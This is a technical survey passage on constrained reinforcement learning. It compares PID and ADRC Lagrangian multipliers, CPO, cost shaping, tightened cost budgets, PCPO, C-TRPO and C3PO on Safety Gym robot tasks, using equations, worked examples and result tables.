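Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat training as a control problem in which the multiplier is the control input and the cost limit is the target. This makes the Lagrangian rule an integral controller, which responds to the sum of all past errors. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit of 25, so it peaks when the cost comes back down to the limit. The cost then keeps falling, and the multiplier is at its lowest when the cost next rises through the limit. The two curves are a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks.

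Their analysis, which extends one by Platt and Barr from 1988, describes how the policy parameters $x$ move under continuous updates:

$$\ddot x+\left(A+\beta\,\nabla c\,\nabla c^{T}\right)\dot x+\alpha\,c\,\nabla c=0$$

This is the equation of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit, and the matrix in brackets acts as friction. A plain Lagrangian method has only $A$, which comes from the curvature of reward and cost and may be too weak to stop the swings. The term with $\beta$ appears if the multiplier also responds to the current excess, and it can add friction but never remove it. In the small model, $\rho$ has this role, and the swings grow at any gain when $\rho=0$.

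PID Lagrangian sets the multiplier from three terms:

$$I\leftarrow\max(0,\ I+c),\qquad \nu=\max\left(0,\ K_P\,c+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\ J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\right)$$

The proportional term responds to the current excess, the integral term to the accumulated excess, and the derivative term to a rise in cost since the last update. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the cost has risen from 28 to 31, the accumulated excess is 100, and the gains are $K_P=0.1$, $K_I=0.01$ and $K_D=0.01$. The multiplier is then 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.03 = 1.63. If the next policy has a cost of 25, the multiplier drops to 1.0, whereas the plain Lagrangian rule would have kept it at about 1.0 for both policies. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it does not slow the decrease.

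CPO's response to cost above the limit resembles proportional control. It depends only on the current measurement, so a constant error leaves a constant excess. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term for this reason, which they call necessary to eliminate violations that persist at convergence.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" added a PID controller for the multiplier to PPO and compared it with a plain Lagrangian method on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. Raising the plain method's learning rate made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the reward fell. At a high rate, the multiplier jumped between extremes, and the robot alternated between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. Adding the proportional term reduced the total cost above the limit during training at nearly all learning rates and kept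 the reward high over a wide range of them. On a button task with the Doggo robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

These results show that memory works better with damping, but not how PID Lagrangian compares with CPO, which was not included. The setup also differed from the 2019 benchmark, with a recurrent policy network and cost limits of 50 to 200 on the Doggo tasks.

The proportional term makes the multiplier somewhat sensitive to noise again. With a standard error of 5.5 in the measured cost and a gain of 1, noise alone would shift the multiplier by 5.5 in a typical batch, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative inputs. The gains also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing all gains by 10, unless the algorithm rescales the reward and cost gradients to equal length. CPO needs no such correction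 because its multiplier grows in proportion to the reward gradient.

A later comparison found less benefit. *Saute RL* (2022), which presents a method for keeping almost every episode within its safety budget, reports no significant difference between PID Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. On a Car Goal task, the average cost during training was 19.9 without a constraint, 16.8 for CPO, 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 13.7 for PID Lagrangian. The worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID Lagrangian and at least 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. The memory in TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier made almost no difference to the average compared with CPO, and none of the three methods moved far from the unconstrained cost.

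CSPO, the 2026 method from the previous section, combines both kinds of multiplier. Belouadah and colleagues add a fresh term to the accumulated multiplier. This term is the current excess divided by the squared length of the cost slope, times a fraction between 0 and 1. On its own, it gives the shortest step that would remove that fraction of the excess if the cost were linear. It becomes zero once the policy complies, and the accumulated part then maintains compliance.

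### ADRC Lagrangian

PID gains that work on one task may fail on another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace the PID rule with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything that affects the cost apart from the multiplier, including noise and policy changes, as a single disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier then cancels the estimate.

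ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost is initially steady at 65 and the speed setting is 0.1 per update, the target is about 54 after ten updates and 33 after thirty. This allows some early violations to avoid a large correction that would overshoot.

The rule is a PID controller that follows this moving target, with gains that depend on the observer's speed $\omega$. With the settings Zhang and colleagues list, the integral gain is $0.1\,\omega$, compared with 0.01 for their PID baseline. When $\omega$ exceeds 0.1, ADRC accumulates the excess faster than the baseline. Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger gains, which a better-tuned PID controller could match.

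They tested three robots on four tasks in OmniSafe, with five seeds each. The violation rate is the share of individual training episodes whose cost exceeded 25. On Car Button, the results were:

| Method | Violation rate | Average cost over training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 90% | 84.1 |
| PPO with PID | 85% | 69.0 |
| PPO with ADRC | 50% | 34.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 74% | 44.8 |
| TRPO with PID | 69% | 37.1 |
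| TRPO with ADRC | 53% | 29.6 |

A policy whose average cost is at the limit can still violate it 50% of the time, but PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 84, which is 59 above the limit, even though its multiplier has memory. At the learning rate of 0.035 that Zhang and colleagues list, an excess of 59 would raise the multiplier by about 2 per update under the plain rule. Within ten updates, reward would make up less than 5% of the objective. Unless the code restricts how fast the multiplier can change, the cost-reducing steps must have been weak on this task, at least in some of the runs. Part of the excess also comes from early training, since PPO-Lagrangian ended close to the limit on the same robot and task in Belouadah and colleagues' experiments.

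On three of the four Ant robot tasks, the plain Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO exceeded the limit in fewer than 1% of episodes, so the task mattered far more than the controller. In an ablation with PPO on a goal task with a racing car, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving target and 79% for PID. Much of the gain therefore comes from the moving target, which plays no part in estimating disturbances.

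Zhang and colleagues also bound the long-run average excess, using a simplified model of how the multiplier affects cost. The bound grows with how fast the disturbance changes and is zero only if the disturbance stops changing. The small model above has the same limitation when $e$ keeps rising.

### How much of the benchmark gap this explains

The multiplier's memory explains well why similar errors left CPO far above the cost limit in 2019 and TRPO-Lagrangian close to it. It also fits OmniSafe's later results on the navigation tasks. But it does not explain where the errors come from, and CPO can meet the limit without memory when the errors are small, as it did in the 2017 tasks and in Gronauer's runs with short steps. A steady error also does not explain CPO's largest excesses well, since recovery steps should have reduced them. The algorithms in the 2019 comparison differed in more than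 the multiplier, because Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm separately.

A direct test would give CPO a memory and change nothing else. Each update would use $c+m$ instead of the excess $c$, where $m$ changes by a small multiple of the measured excess and never falls below zero. In the steady-excess example, $m$ would settle at 10, automatically lowering CPO's target to 15 so that the cost ends up at 25. If the cost stayed at 35 while $m$ kept growing, the problem would be the cost-reducing steps, not the lack of memory. The test should also record how often CPO takes recovery steps, because a larger $m$ triggers more of them and could itself cause swings.

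The reverse test is to run PID Lagrangian with $K_I=0$, which removes the multiplier's memory. If the model is right, the cost should then settle above the limit on tasks where the full controller meets it.

Existing training logs could provide an easier check. Plotting each update's excess against the previous update's and fitting a straight line gives $1-\rho$ as the slope and $e$ as the intercept. Sampling noise flattens the line and makes $\rho$ look larger than it is, so measuring each policy's cost would take many more than 30 episodes. None of the studies cited here reports any of these three tests.

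## Cost shaping and tightened budgets

A CPO update that kept track of past cost violations would lower its cost target until the measured cost met the limit. A designer can also lower the target by hand, either by adding a non-negative term to the cost of each step (cost shaping) or by replacing the cost limit with a lower one (a tightened budget).

Tightening the limit changes only the excess $c$ in the constraint $c+b^{T}x\le 0$, while shaping the cost can also change the slope $b$. Lowering the limit from 25 to 16 raises $c$ by 9, so CPO starts correcting earlier, but with the same estimate of which actions raise the cost. If shaping adds a larger term near hazards, actions that lead towards a hazard get higher estimated costs, and $b$ changes accordingly. If the added term is the same in every state, shaping amounts to tightening. For example, an extra cost of 0.009 on each of 1,000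 steps adds 9 to every episode, so holding the shaped cost at 25 holds the real cost at 16.

### CPO's failure predictor

Achiam and colleagues proposed shaping as a safety factor against the errors in their practical algorithm. Their version has four steps:

1. The designer divides the states into safe and unsafe ones, and each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1.
2. A small network, with a single hidden layer of 32 units, estimates the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next $T$ steps. The horizon $T$ was 5 for the point mass and 20 for the ant and the humanoid.
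3. After each batch, the network trains for 25 gradient steps (10 in the ant's Gather task) to reduce its prediction error. The batch supplies the correct answers, because it shows what happened after each state.
4. CPO adds the prediction to the cost and constrains the total.

If $P_T(s)$ is the prediction and $w$ is a weight, the shaped cost is

$$C^{+}(s)=C(s)+w\,P_T(s)$$

The added term is never negative, so for any policy the shaped cost return is at least as large as the real one. A policy that meets the limit on the shaped cost therefore also meets it on the real cost, no matter how wrong the predictor is.

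Shaping also changes when the cost arrives. Suppose the robot turns towards a hazard 20 steps away. The real cost stays at 0 until the robot crosses the edge, then jumps to 1. With $\lambda=0.5$ for costs, as in the ant tasks, a cost 20 steps later has a weight of less than one in a million in the turn's advantage estimate, so the estimate reflects the risk only if the critic already predicts it. With shaping, if the turn raises the predicted probability of entering the hazard from 0.1 to 0.7, the shaped cost rises by 0.6 at once. The critic also learns from a signal that changes gradually instead of one that is 0 on almost every step.

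The size of this margin relative to the true cost depends on how long the robot stays in the hazard. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the robot is certain to enter, and the weight is 1. The 20 steps before entry then add about 20 to the cost, whether the robot stays in the hazard for 20 steps or crosses its edge in two. The 20-step crossing costs about 40 instead of 20, and the two-step crossing costs about 22 instead of 2. With a limit of 25, a single two-step crossing would use up nearly the whole allowance.

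Rare costs make this problem worse. The ant's Gather task has a limit of 0.2 bombs per 500-step episode, so at a weight of 1, an average prediction of 0.0004 per step would reach the limit. Achiam and colleagues used a weight of 1 in the Circle tasks but 0.01 in this one, which raises that figure to 0.04. They do not explain the choice, but this is a likely reason.

### The 2017 ablation

When Achiam and colleagues turned off cost shaping in the two ant tasks, CPO still nearly met the real limit. Shaping removed nearly all of the remaining excess.

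The result is encouraging, but there was little excess cost to remove, so it provides little evidence about Safety Gym, where CPO ended far above the limit. The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of the early warning from that of the safety margin. One could do so by training CPO without shaping but with a lower limit, chosen so that the real cost ends up the same. If the shaped version then earned more reward, the early warning would have a benefit beyond the margin.

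### Limits below zero

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) studies the case where no violation is acceptable. The experiments use Safety Gym with batches of 30,000 steps and a trust-region radius of 0.01, which they describe as the benchmark's hand-tuned defaults. In their hazard tasks, the cost grows with how far the robot is inside the hazard's edge, so the cost values are not counts of unsafe steps.

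With a limit of 0.5, the average cost of both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fell to 0.5. With a limit of 0, neither method's average cost reached zero, even after training converged. The experiments also included negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came near zero violation at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but with a large loss of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did at a limit of 0.

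A negative cost limit makes CPO update as conservatively as possible, considering only the constraint, whereas a Lagrangian method applies roughly the same penalty as before. Both behaviors follow from the methods' update rules.

Cost cannot fall below 0, so with a limit of −1 the excess is always at least 1. When a single update cannot remove that excess, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward. This happens at nearly every update once the robot is safe, because the cost slope is then almost flat. With a limit of −0.1, the excess for a safe robot is only 0.1, which some updates can still appear to remove while also improving reward. With a limit of zero, CPO's linear model lets a policy with no cost step in any direction, and even an excess of 0.1 prevents this.

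In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier grows at a rate proportional to the cost minus the limit. At a cost of 20, changing the limit from 0 to −1 makes the multiplier grow 5% faster. The speedup is larger when the cost is near zero, but by then the multiplier is already high, and a little more weight on cost hardly changes the policy.

The experiment therefore shows what happens when a constraint is impossible to satisfy, not that tightening fails for Lagrangian methods in general. If the limit is tightened from 25 to 16, a policy can still comply, and the Lagrange multiplier should settle at a value where the cost is 16.

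### Searching for a better cost

He and colleagues also tried replacing the sparse cost with one based on the distance to the nearest hazard. Each version has a serious flaw for at least one method:

| Cost of a step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| The distance by which the robot got closer, or 0 if it moved away | Zero violation, much lower reward | Near zero violation, satisfactory reward |
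| 1 if the robot did not move away, otherwise 0 | Zero violation, very low reward | Near zero violation, very low reward |
| The change in distance, negative if the robot moved away | Violations remain | Violations remain |

He and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to the negative costs, which make a limit of zero meaningless. Over an episode, the changes in distance sum to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, regardless of how many hazards the robot crossed in between, so this cost hardly distinguishes a safe policy from a reckless one. Achiam and colleagues prove a general version of this for discounted returns, in which adding $\gamma f(s')-f(s)$ to the signal, for any function $f$ of the state, shifts every policy's return by the same constant. Cost shaping works only because its added term is never negative and so does not cancel in this way.

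AutoCost, the method that gives the paper its name, searches for the added cost automatically. Each candidate is a tiny network with four hidden units and 41 parameters, which reads the robot's hazard sensors and outputs a positive number. The search has four parts:

1. It starts with 50 random candidates.
2. For each candidate, it trains one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent on the real cost plus the added cost, then averages the real costs of the two final policies.
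3. It keeps the best 10% of candidates. If more than 10% have reached zero violation, it keeps those with the highest reward.
4. It adds random noise to the surviving candidates' parameters, or rescales them, to produce the next generation.

The search took about 54 hours on one machine, compared with about four for a single training run, and used only one task, in which the Point robot drives to goals around hazards. He and colleagues then tested the winning cost, with five seeds, on tasks where the robot pushes a box or avoids pillars instead. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both converged to zero violation with the added cost but not without it, and both earned less reward with it. The same cost worked for both methods with the Car robot, but only for PPO-Lagrangian with the four-legged Doggo, where CPO earned almost no reward with or without it.

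A map of the winning cost shows high values right next to the hazard, so the search rediscovered a safety margin around it. A hand-made margin, labeled "3x", also achieved zero violation but earned much less reward. The comparison slightly favors the searched cost, because the search selected for reward. Still, it suggests that the shape of an added cost matters as well as its size.

The real cost fell to the limit of zero during training, but the combined cost could not, because the network's sigmoid output is always above 0. CPO was therefore always above its limit, as it is with a negative limit. The main difference is that the added cost decreases as the robot moves away from a hazard, which gives the update a useful direction even when the real cost is zero. He and colleagues used a limit of zero in all these tests, so their results do not show how much an added cost would help at a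 limit of 25.

### Choosing a margin

Tightening the budget means training against a lower cost limit, which requires no extra network. Suppose CPO fully corrects each measured excess, so the new policy's cost differs from its target only by the measurement error. With 30 episodes per batch, the standard error in the running example is 5.5. A normally distributed error stays below 1.64 standard errors 95% of the time, and 1.64 × 5.5 is about 9. Training against a limit of 16 should therefore keep about 95% of policies below the actual limit of 25.

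This covers noise but not a lasting excess of the kind in the steady-excess model, which has to be added:

| Situation | Lasting excess | Allowance for noise | Limit to train against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, 30 episodes per batch | 0 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Noise only, 120 episodes per batch | 0 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| Tilted cost slope that holds the cost at 28 | 3 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Each update removes 20% of the excess and adds 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
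| Average excess of CPO on OmniSafe's navigation tasks | 15 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The allowance for noise is smaller in the fourth row because an update that removes only a fifth of the measured excess also responds to only a fifth of the measurement error. In the last row, the margin takes up almost the entire budget, so if a lower limit didn't change the size of the error, the robot would have to aim for about one unsafe step per episode to stay below 25.

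If the robot crosses hazards at random times, safer policies have less variable costs, so the margin can be smaller. At an average cost of 16, the standard error would be about 4.4, and a margin of 7 would be enough. But a 5% chance of exceeding the limit at each update would still put about 17 of 333 policies over it. For a 95% chance that no policy in the run exceeds 25, the margin has to be about 3.6 standard errors, or 20.

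The margin also has an upper limit. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that a Lagrangian method can achieve zero violation with a tightened constraint, but only if the margin is smaller than the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. If the safest policy a robot can learn has a cost of 10, the margin for a limit of 25 must be below 15. In the proof, the violation left after $T$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the margin takes about four times as many updates. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) tested a margin of 0.1 on a small random problem. After finite training, its individual policies met the original constraint, so the result did not rely on averaging safe policies with unsafe ones.

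Neither result applies directly to CPO, whose excess does not have to shrink with more updates. The nearest practical test is in *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained CPO with four cost limits on a benchmark where simulated robot hands play the piano under safety constraints. Stricter limits lowered the reward, and CPO still exceeded the strictest one. A designer therefore cannot assume that lowering the limit by 9 will lower the final cost by 9.

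### Budgets that change during training

A fixed margin is right only while the error stays constant. Suppose the lasting excess is 10 while the robot is learning to drive and 2 once it drives well. A margin of 2 leaves the cost at 33 in the early phase. A margin of 10 keeps the early cost at the limit of 25, but the final policy then has a cost of 17 and gives up reward unnecessarily. The error can also grow late in training.

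Simmer, proposed by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, starts with a strict cost budget and relaxes it. They had observed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. On Safety Gym, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They also propose two ways to adjust the budget automatically. One is a controller that lowers it when the measured cost is above a planned schedule and raises it when the cost is below. The other uses Q-learning to decide whether to raise the budget one level, lower it one level or leave it unchanged.

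With the fixed schedule, Simmer earned about as much reward as PID Lagrangian on six tasks with the Point and Car robots, generally with lower costs. But Simmer also gives the policy its remaining budget for the current episode, which the PID baseline lacked. On a simpler pendulum swing-up task, that information alone nearly eliminated violations of the average limit, so the schedule may explain only part of Simmer's advantage. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Simmer needs more data, because it effectively learns a series of safe policies, and that some initial burst of violations is unavoidable. They used CPO only as a baseline.

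Starting with a strict limit would make little difference to a robot that begins at a cost of 60, because CPO takes the same recovery steps whether the limit is 10 or 25. It would help more if the robot started out safe and became dangerous as it learned. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) analyzes margins that shrink over time for a method with a multiplier. In its bounds, a larger margin reduces the violation but increases the lost reward, which is a reason to use a large margin only while the errors are large.

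Other schedules start with a loose limit and tighten it. *Safety Modulation* (2025) multiplies the limit by a factor that starts above 1 and falls linearly to 1. With a starting factor of 2 and a 100-epoch schedule, a limit of 25 would start at 50, reach 25 after 100 epochs, and stay there. The limit starts loose because an inaccurate early cost critic can penalize the robot too heavily, and because a robot that settles into safe behavior too early may never learn the task. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) ties the budget to the agent's current performance, keeping it as close to the final budget as possible while still providing a useful learning signal.

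The moving target of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, also tightens gradually, to keep the multiplier from overshooting. CPO has no stored multiplier, but a gradually falling limit would keep it out of recovery steps. In the earlier example, a recovery step lowers the cost by 5 and the reward by 3, whereas a step that only has to lower the cost by 3 raises the reward by 1.4. From a cost of 60, recovery steps reach the limit of 25 after seven updates and lose 21 in reward. A target that falls by 3 per update reaches the limit in 12 updates and gains about 17 in reward. Because the cost falls more slowly, this adds about 2,500 unsafe steps, at 30 episodes per update. A designer who cares only about the final policy might accept this, but it would raise the cost rate.

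### Objections and replies

A margin lowers the robot's reward. He et al. found this with both their searched cost and negative limits. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a robot that earns reward by crossing hazards has to cross fewer of them. But the size of the loss depends on the design. Their searched cost lost less reward than the hand-made margin, and in the table above, quadrupling the batch halves the margin needed for noise.

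A more serious problem is that an added cost can make a safe route score worse than an unsafe one. Suppose the failure predictor wrongly gives a probability of 0.15 to every state on a safe 300-step detour, so the detour's shaped cost is 45. A short route with 20 steps of approach and 10 steps in a hazard has a shaped cost of about 30, so lowering the shaped cost would push the robot off the detour and into the hazard. The upper bound still holds, but it doesn't help because neither route meets a limit of 25. A fixed, hand-made cost would keep this error, while in CPO's version it should fade as long as the robot sometimes takes the detour, because the data from those trips will contain no unsafe states.

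The predictor adds a second source of bias to that of the cost critic. It learns from policies that CPO has already replaced, so its warnings may come late when the robot's behavior changes. But its task is easier than the critic's, because it predicts whether something will happen within 5 or 20 steps and learns from recorded outcomes, while the critic has to estimate all future costs. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar condition. It uses a filter that blocks actions whose predicted cost is above a threshold, and the threshold sometimes tightens. Tightening reduces the risk only if the predictor ranks actions roughly in the order of their true risk.

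A tightened budget avoids this dependence because the margin relies only on recorded episode costs. But it does not correct the error in the cost gradient, so if the recovery steps do not lower the real cost, a lower limit only makes CPO take more of them.

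## Changing the trust-region step itself

A lower limit or a shaped cost changes CPO's target but not its update rule. Other methods change the rule. PCPO splits the update into a reward step and a correction, C-TRPO reshapes the trust region near the limit, and C-TRPO's successor replaces the trust region with a penalty. All three still depend on estimates of the cost gradient and of how far the cost exceeds the limit.

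### A reward step followed by a projection

PCPO targets CPO's behavior above the limit. CPO's recovery step ignores reward, and *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* argues that this can make learning slow. PCPO first takes a plain TRPO step $x_R$, which ignores cost. It then moves to the nearest point at which the linear model predicts that the limit holds:

$$x=x_R-\max\left(0,\ \frac{c+b^{T}x_R}{b^{T}L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b$$

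The matrix $L$ determines which point counts as nearest. With $L=H$, PCPO measures distance by KL divergence, and with the identity matrix it uses the Euclidean distance between parameters.

The numerator $c+b^{T}x_R$ is the excess predicted after the reward step, and it uses the same batch estimates $c$ and $b$ as CPO. The projection would therefore correct nothing in the earlier example of a tilted slope, where a step with no predicted effect raises the cost from 25 to 28. PCPO also has the same worst-case bound as CPO when it starts from a compliant policy.

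The two methods differ in how far they move. In the running example, with a limit of 25 and a KL projection:

| Starting cost | Method | Predicted cost | Predicted reward change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | CPO | 25 | +4.5 | 0.010 |
| 24 | PCPO | 25 | +3.8 | 0.007 |
| 40 | CPO | 35 | −3.0 | 0.010 |
| 40 | PCPO | 25 | −5.8 | 0.096 |

From a cost of 40, PCPO's step is sized to remove the whole excess at once, so it ends far outside the trust region. The bound is also looser, because for a policy over the limit its radius $\delta$ becomes $\delta+c^2/(2b^{T}H^{-1}b)$, which is 0.1 here instead of 0.01.

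PCPO therefore gives up CPO's protection against linearization errors when the excess is large. With the curvature of 40 from the earlier example, the linearization error for a step this long would be about 48, so an update meant to lower the cost from 40 to 25 would raise it to about 73. The error for CPO's recovery step would be only 5, though in this example that cancels the intended reduction.

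Belouadah and colleagues argue that trying to remove all the excess cost in one update is too aggressive when gradients are noisy, so their correction aims to remove only a fraction of it.

The paper compared PCPO with CPO on the 2017 Circle and Gather tasks and on two traffic tasks, with five runs each. It reports 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. But every algorithm used a radius of 0.0001, a hundredth of the value Achiam and colleagues used. In the running example, CPO's recovery step then lowers the predicted cost by only 0.5 instead of 5. The small radius also shortens PCPO's reward step but doesn't limit its projection, so it slows CPO's recovery from a large excess but not PCPO's. In OmniSafe's benchmark, PCPO exceeded the cost limit on seven of eight navigation tasks.

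The choice of $L$ does affect one source of error. The version with ordinary distance complied better with the limits, but its reward fluctuated more. The paper's explanation is that a poor estimate of $H$ can turn the KL projection in a bad direction. Using ordinary distance avoids multiplying $b$ by $H^{-1}$. This removes the amplified noise described earlier but not the errors in $b$ itself.

### A trust region that narrows near the limit

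Milosevic and colleagues blame CPO's overshoot on noisy cost advantages and on a constraint that has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. In the running example, a plain TRPO step raises the predicted cost by 3, so CPO takes that step whenever the current cost is 22 or less. Taking it from 22 brings the predicted cost to the limit of 25, which leaves no margin for errors in the cost advantages.

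Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO) builds the cost limit into the measure of distance between policies. Let $z=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ be the current policy's margin below the limit. C-TRPO adds a barrier term to the KL divergence, based on a convex function $\phi$ of the margin that becomes infinitely steep as the margin approaches zero. The term is the gap between $\phi$ at the new policy's margin and the linear extrapolation of $\phi$ from $z$. If C-TRPO started from a safe policy and could solve this update exactly, it would never exceed the limit.

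It cannot, because the term requires the new policy's cost return, and that policy has not run yet. C-TRPO substitutes the surrogate's predicted change in cost, $y$. With $\phi(z)=z\log z$, which Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments, the trust region becomes

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)+\beta\left[y-(z-y)\log\frac{z}{z-y}\right]\le\delta$$

A barrier term in the trust-region distance makes any policy whose predicted cost exceeds the limit infinitely far away. The parameter $\beta$ sets the barrier's strength, and as it approaches zero the update approaches CPO's. For small steps, the barrier replaces the curvature matrix $H$ with $H+(\beta/z)\,bb^{T}$, where $z$ is the remaining margin below the cost limit and $b$ is the cost gradient. The added curvature grows without bound as the margin shrinks, but it applies only along the cost gradient.

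Suppose $\beta=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and costs are episode totals. If the policy moves straight up the cost slope, the largest allowed steps are:

| Cost | Margin | Largest step | Predicted rise, C-TRPO | Predicted rise, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0.044 | 0.44 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.31 | 5 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1 |

The allowed step shrinks roughly with the square root of the margin, so cutting the margin to a tenth reduces the step to about a third.

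These numbers depend on the units of cost. On a per-step scale, where the limit is 0.025, the same barrier would be a thousand times weaker relative to the KL divergence. C-TRPO could then raise the episode cost from 15 by about 4.7, or from 24 to the limit. The alternative $\phi(z)=-\log z$ does not have this problem, because it depends only on the share of the margin that a step uses.

The barrier does not shorten sideways steps, which have no predicted effect on cost. These steps can still have a length of 0.5, and in the linearization example the curvature then adds 5 to the cost. A policy with a cost of 24 would end up at 29, however strong the barrier is. A tilted slope causes the same problem. C-TRPO's worst-case bound reflects this gap, since it subtracts the barrier term from $\delta$, and that term is zero for a sideways step.

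### Recovery with a lower target

C-TRPO still needs a recovery step, because errors in the update can push the policy over the cost limit and an untrained policy may start above it. When the policy is over the limit, C-TRPO takes the same recovery step as CPO.

A policy that has just returned below the limit has almost no margin. The barrier then shrinks the trust region in both directions along the cost gradient, so the policy can hardly move further from the limit and may get stuck there. Milosevic and colleagues therefore add what they call hysteresis, which continues the recovery until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit (0.8 in their experiments). With a limit of 25, a policy that reaches 26 must come down to 20 before C-TRPO optimizes reward again.

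The margin is still an estimate from a batch of episodes. With the standard error of 5.5 assumed earlier, a policy with a true cost of 24 would measure above 25 in about 43% of batches. Sampling noise would therefore start many recoveries, and each would push the policy towards a cost of 20.

### Results for C-TRPO

Milosevic and colleagues trained C-TRPO and nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds, 10 million steps and a limit of 25. The table gives the cost regret, or cumulative excess:

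| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 1,324 | 244 | 251 | 2,774 | 1,417 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1,142 | 105 | 81 | 2,547 | 2,094 |
| Hopper velocity | 3,568 | 1,056 | 1,423 | 6,076 | 3,650 |
| Humanoid velocity | 117 | 186 | 56 | 1,110 | 914 |
| Racecar Circle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 4,060 | 4,890 | 2,574 |
| Point Goal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 2,674 | 4,095 | 2,234 |
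| Point Push | 2,701 | 2,626 | 1,825 | 2,828 | 1,981 |
| Car Button | 6,067 | 6,300 | 7,334 | 10,343 | 3,256 |

C-TRPO cut the total excess by 74% compared with CPO on the four velocity tasks, but by only 5% on the four navigation tasks. Most of that smaller reduction came from Racecar Circle. On the goal, push and button tasks, the two methods were within 4% of each other.

The final costs show the same split. C-TRPO ended with a lower cost than CPO on Ant (18.8 against 25.1) and Hopper (20.4 against 25.7), but a higher cost on Point Goal (29.6 against 28.2) and Car Button (36.8 against 33.5). Its reward stayed within 2% of CPO's on all four velocity tasks. PCPO kept its excess low on the velocity tasks but lost much more reward, earning 55% of CPO's reward on Ant and 43% on HalfCheetah.

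TRPO-Lagrangian accumulated more excess cost than CPO on every task, even though its final cost was at or below the limit on seven of the eight tasks, compared with three for CPO. A multiplier with memory can therefore produce a final policy that meets the limit even after more excess cost during training, as expected if the cost swings around the limit.

### A penalty instead of a trust region

C-TRPO inherits TRPO's expensive updates. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, propose a cheaper successor, C3PO, which adds a penalty to PPO. If $y$ is again the predicted change in cost and $z$ is the margin, C3PO maximizes the surrogate reward minus

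$$\kappa\,\max\left(0,\ y-\min(z,\ wz)\right)$$

Below the limit, the penalty starts once an update is predicted to use more than a share $w$ of the remaining margin. The experiments used $w=0.05$, so with a limit of 25, a policy at a cost of 15 can add 0.5 before the penalty applies, and a policy at 24 can add 0.05. Above the limit, $z$ is negative and the penalty pushes the update to remove the whole excess. C3PO keeps reward in the objective throughout, so it has no separate recovery step.

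A "central path" is the sequence of solutions that an optimizer passes through as it gradually weakens a barrier. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy which reaches the limit too early can settle into behavior that complies but earns little reward. If so, approaching the limit slowly would improve the final reward as well as safety.

They tested C3PO on the same eight tasks, again with five seeds and 10 million steps. Each cell gives the final reward, then the final cost:

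| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | C3PO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3,106 / 25.1 | 3,019 / 13.2 | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,210 / 28.9 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,824 / 23.1 | 2,841 / 12.1 | 2,458 / 13.3 | 3,033 / 23.2 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,696 / 25.7 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1,674 / 9.9 | 240 / 38.8 |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,569 / 16.2 | 5,746 / 12.2 | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,814 / 12.7 |
| Racecar Circle | 29.8 / 23.1 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 25.9 / 5.0 | 30.9 / 31.7 |
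| Point Goal | 20.4 / 28.2 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 23.8 / 37.9 | 9.4 / 22.5 |
| Point Push | 0.7 / 28.9 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 4.5 / 20.2 | 0.6 / 18.2 |
| Car Button | 1.1 / 33.5 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 2.3 / 53.4 | 0.3 / 39.2 |

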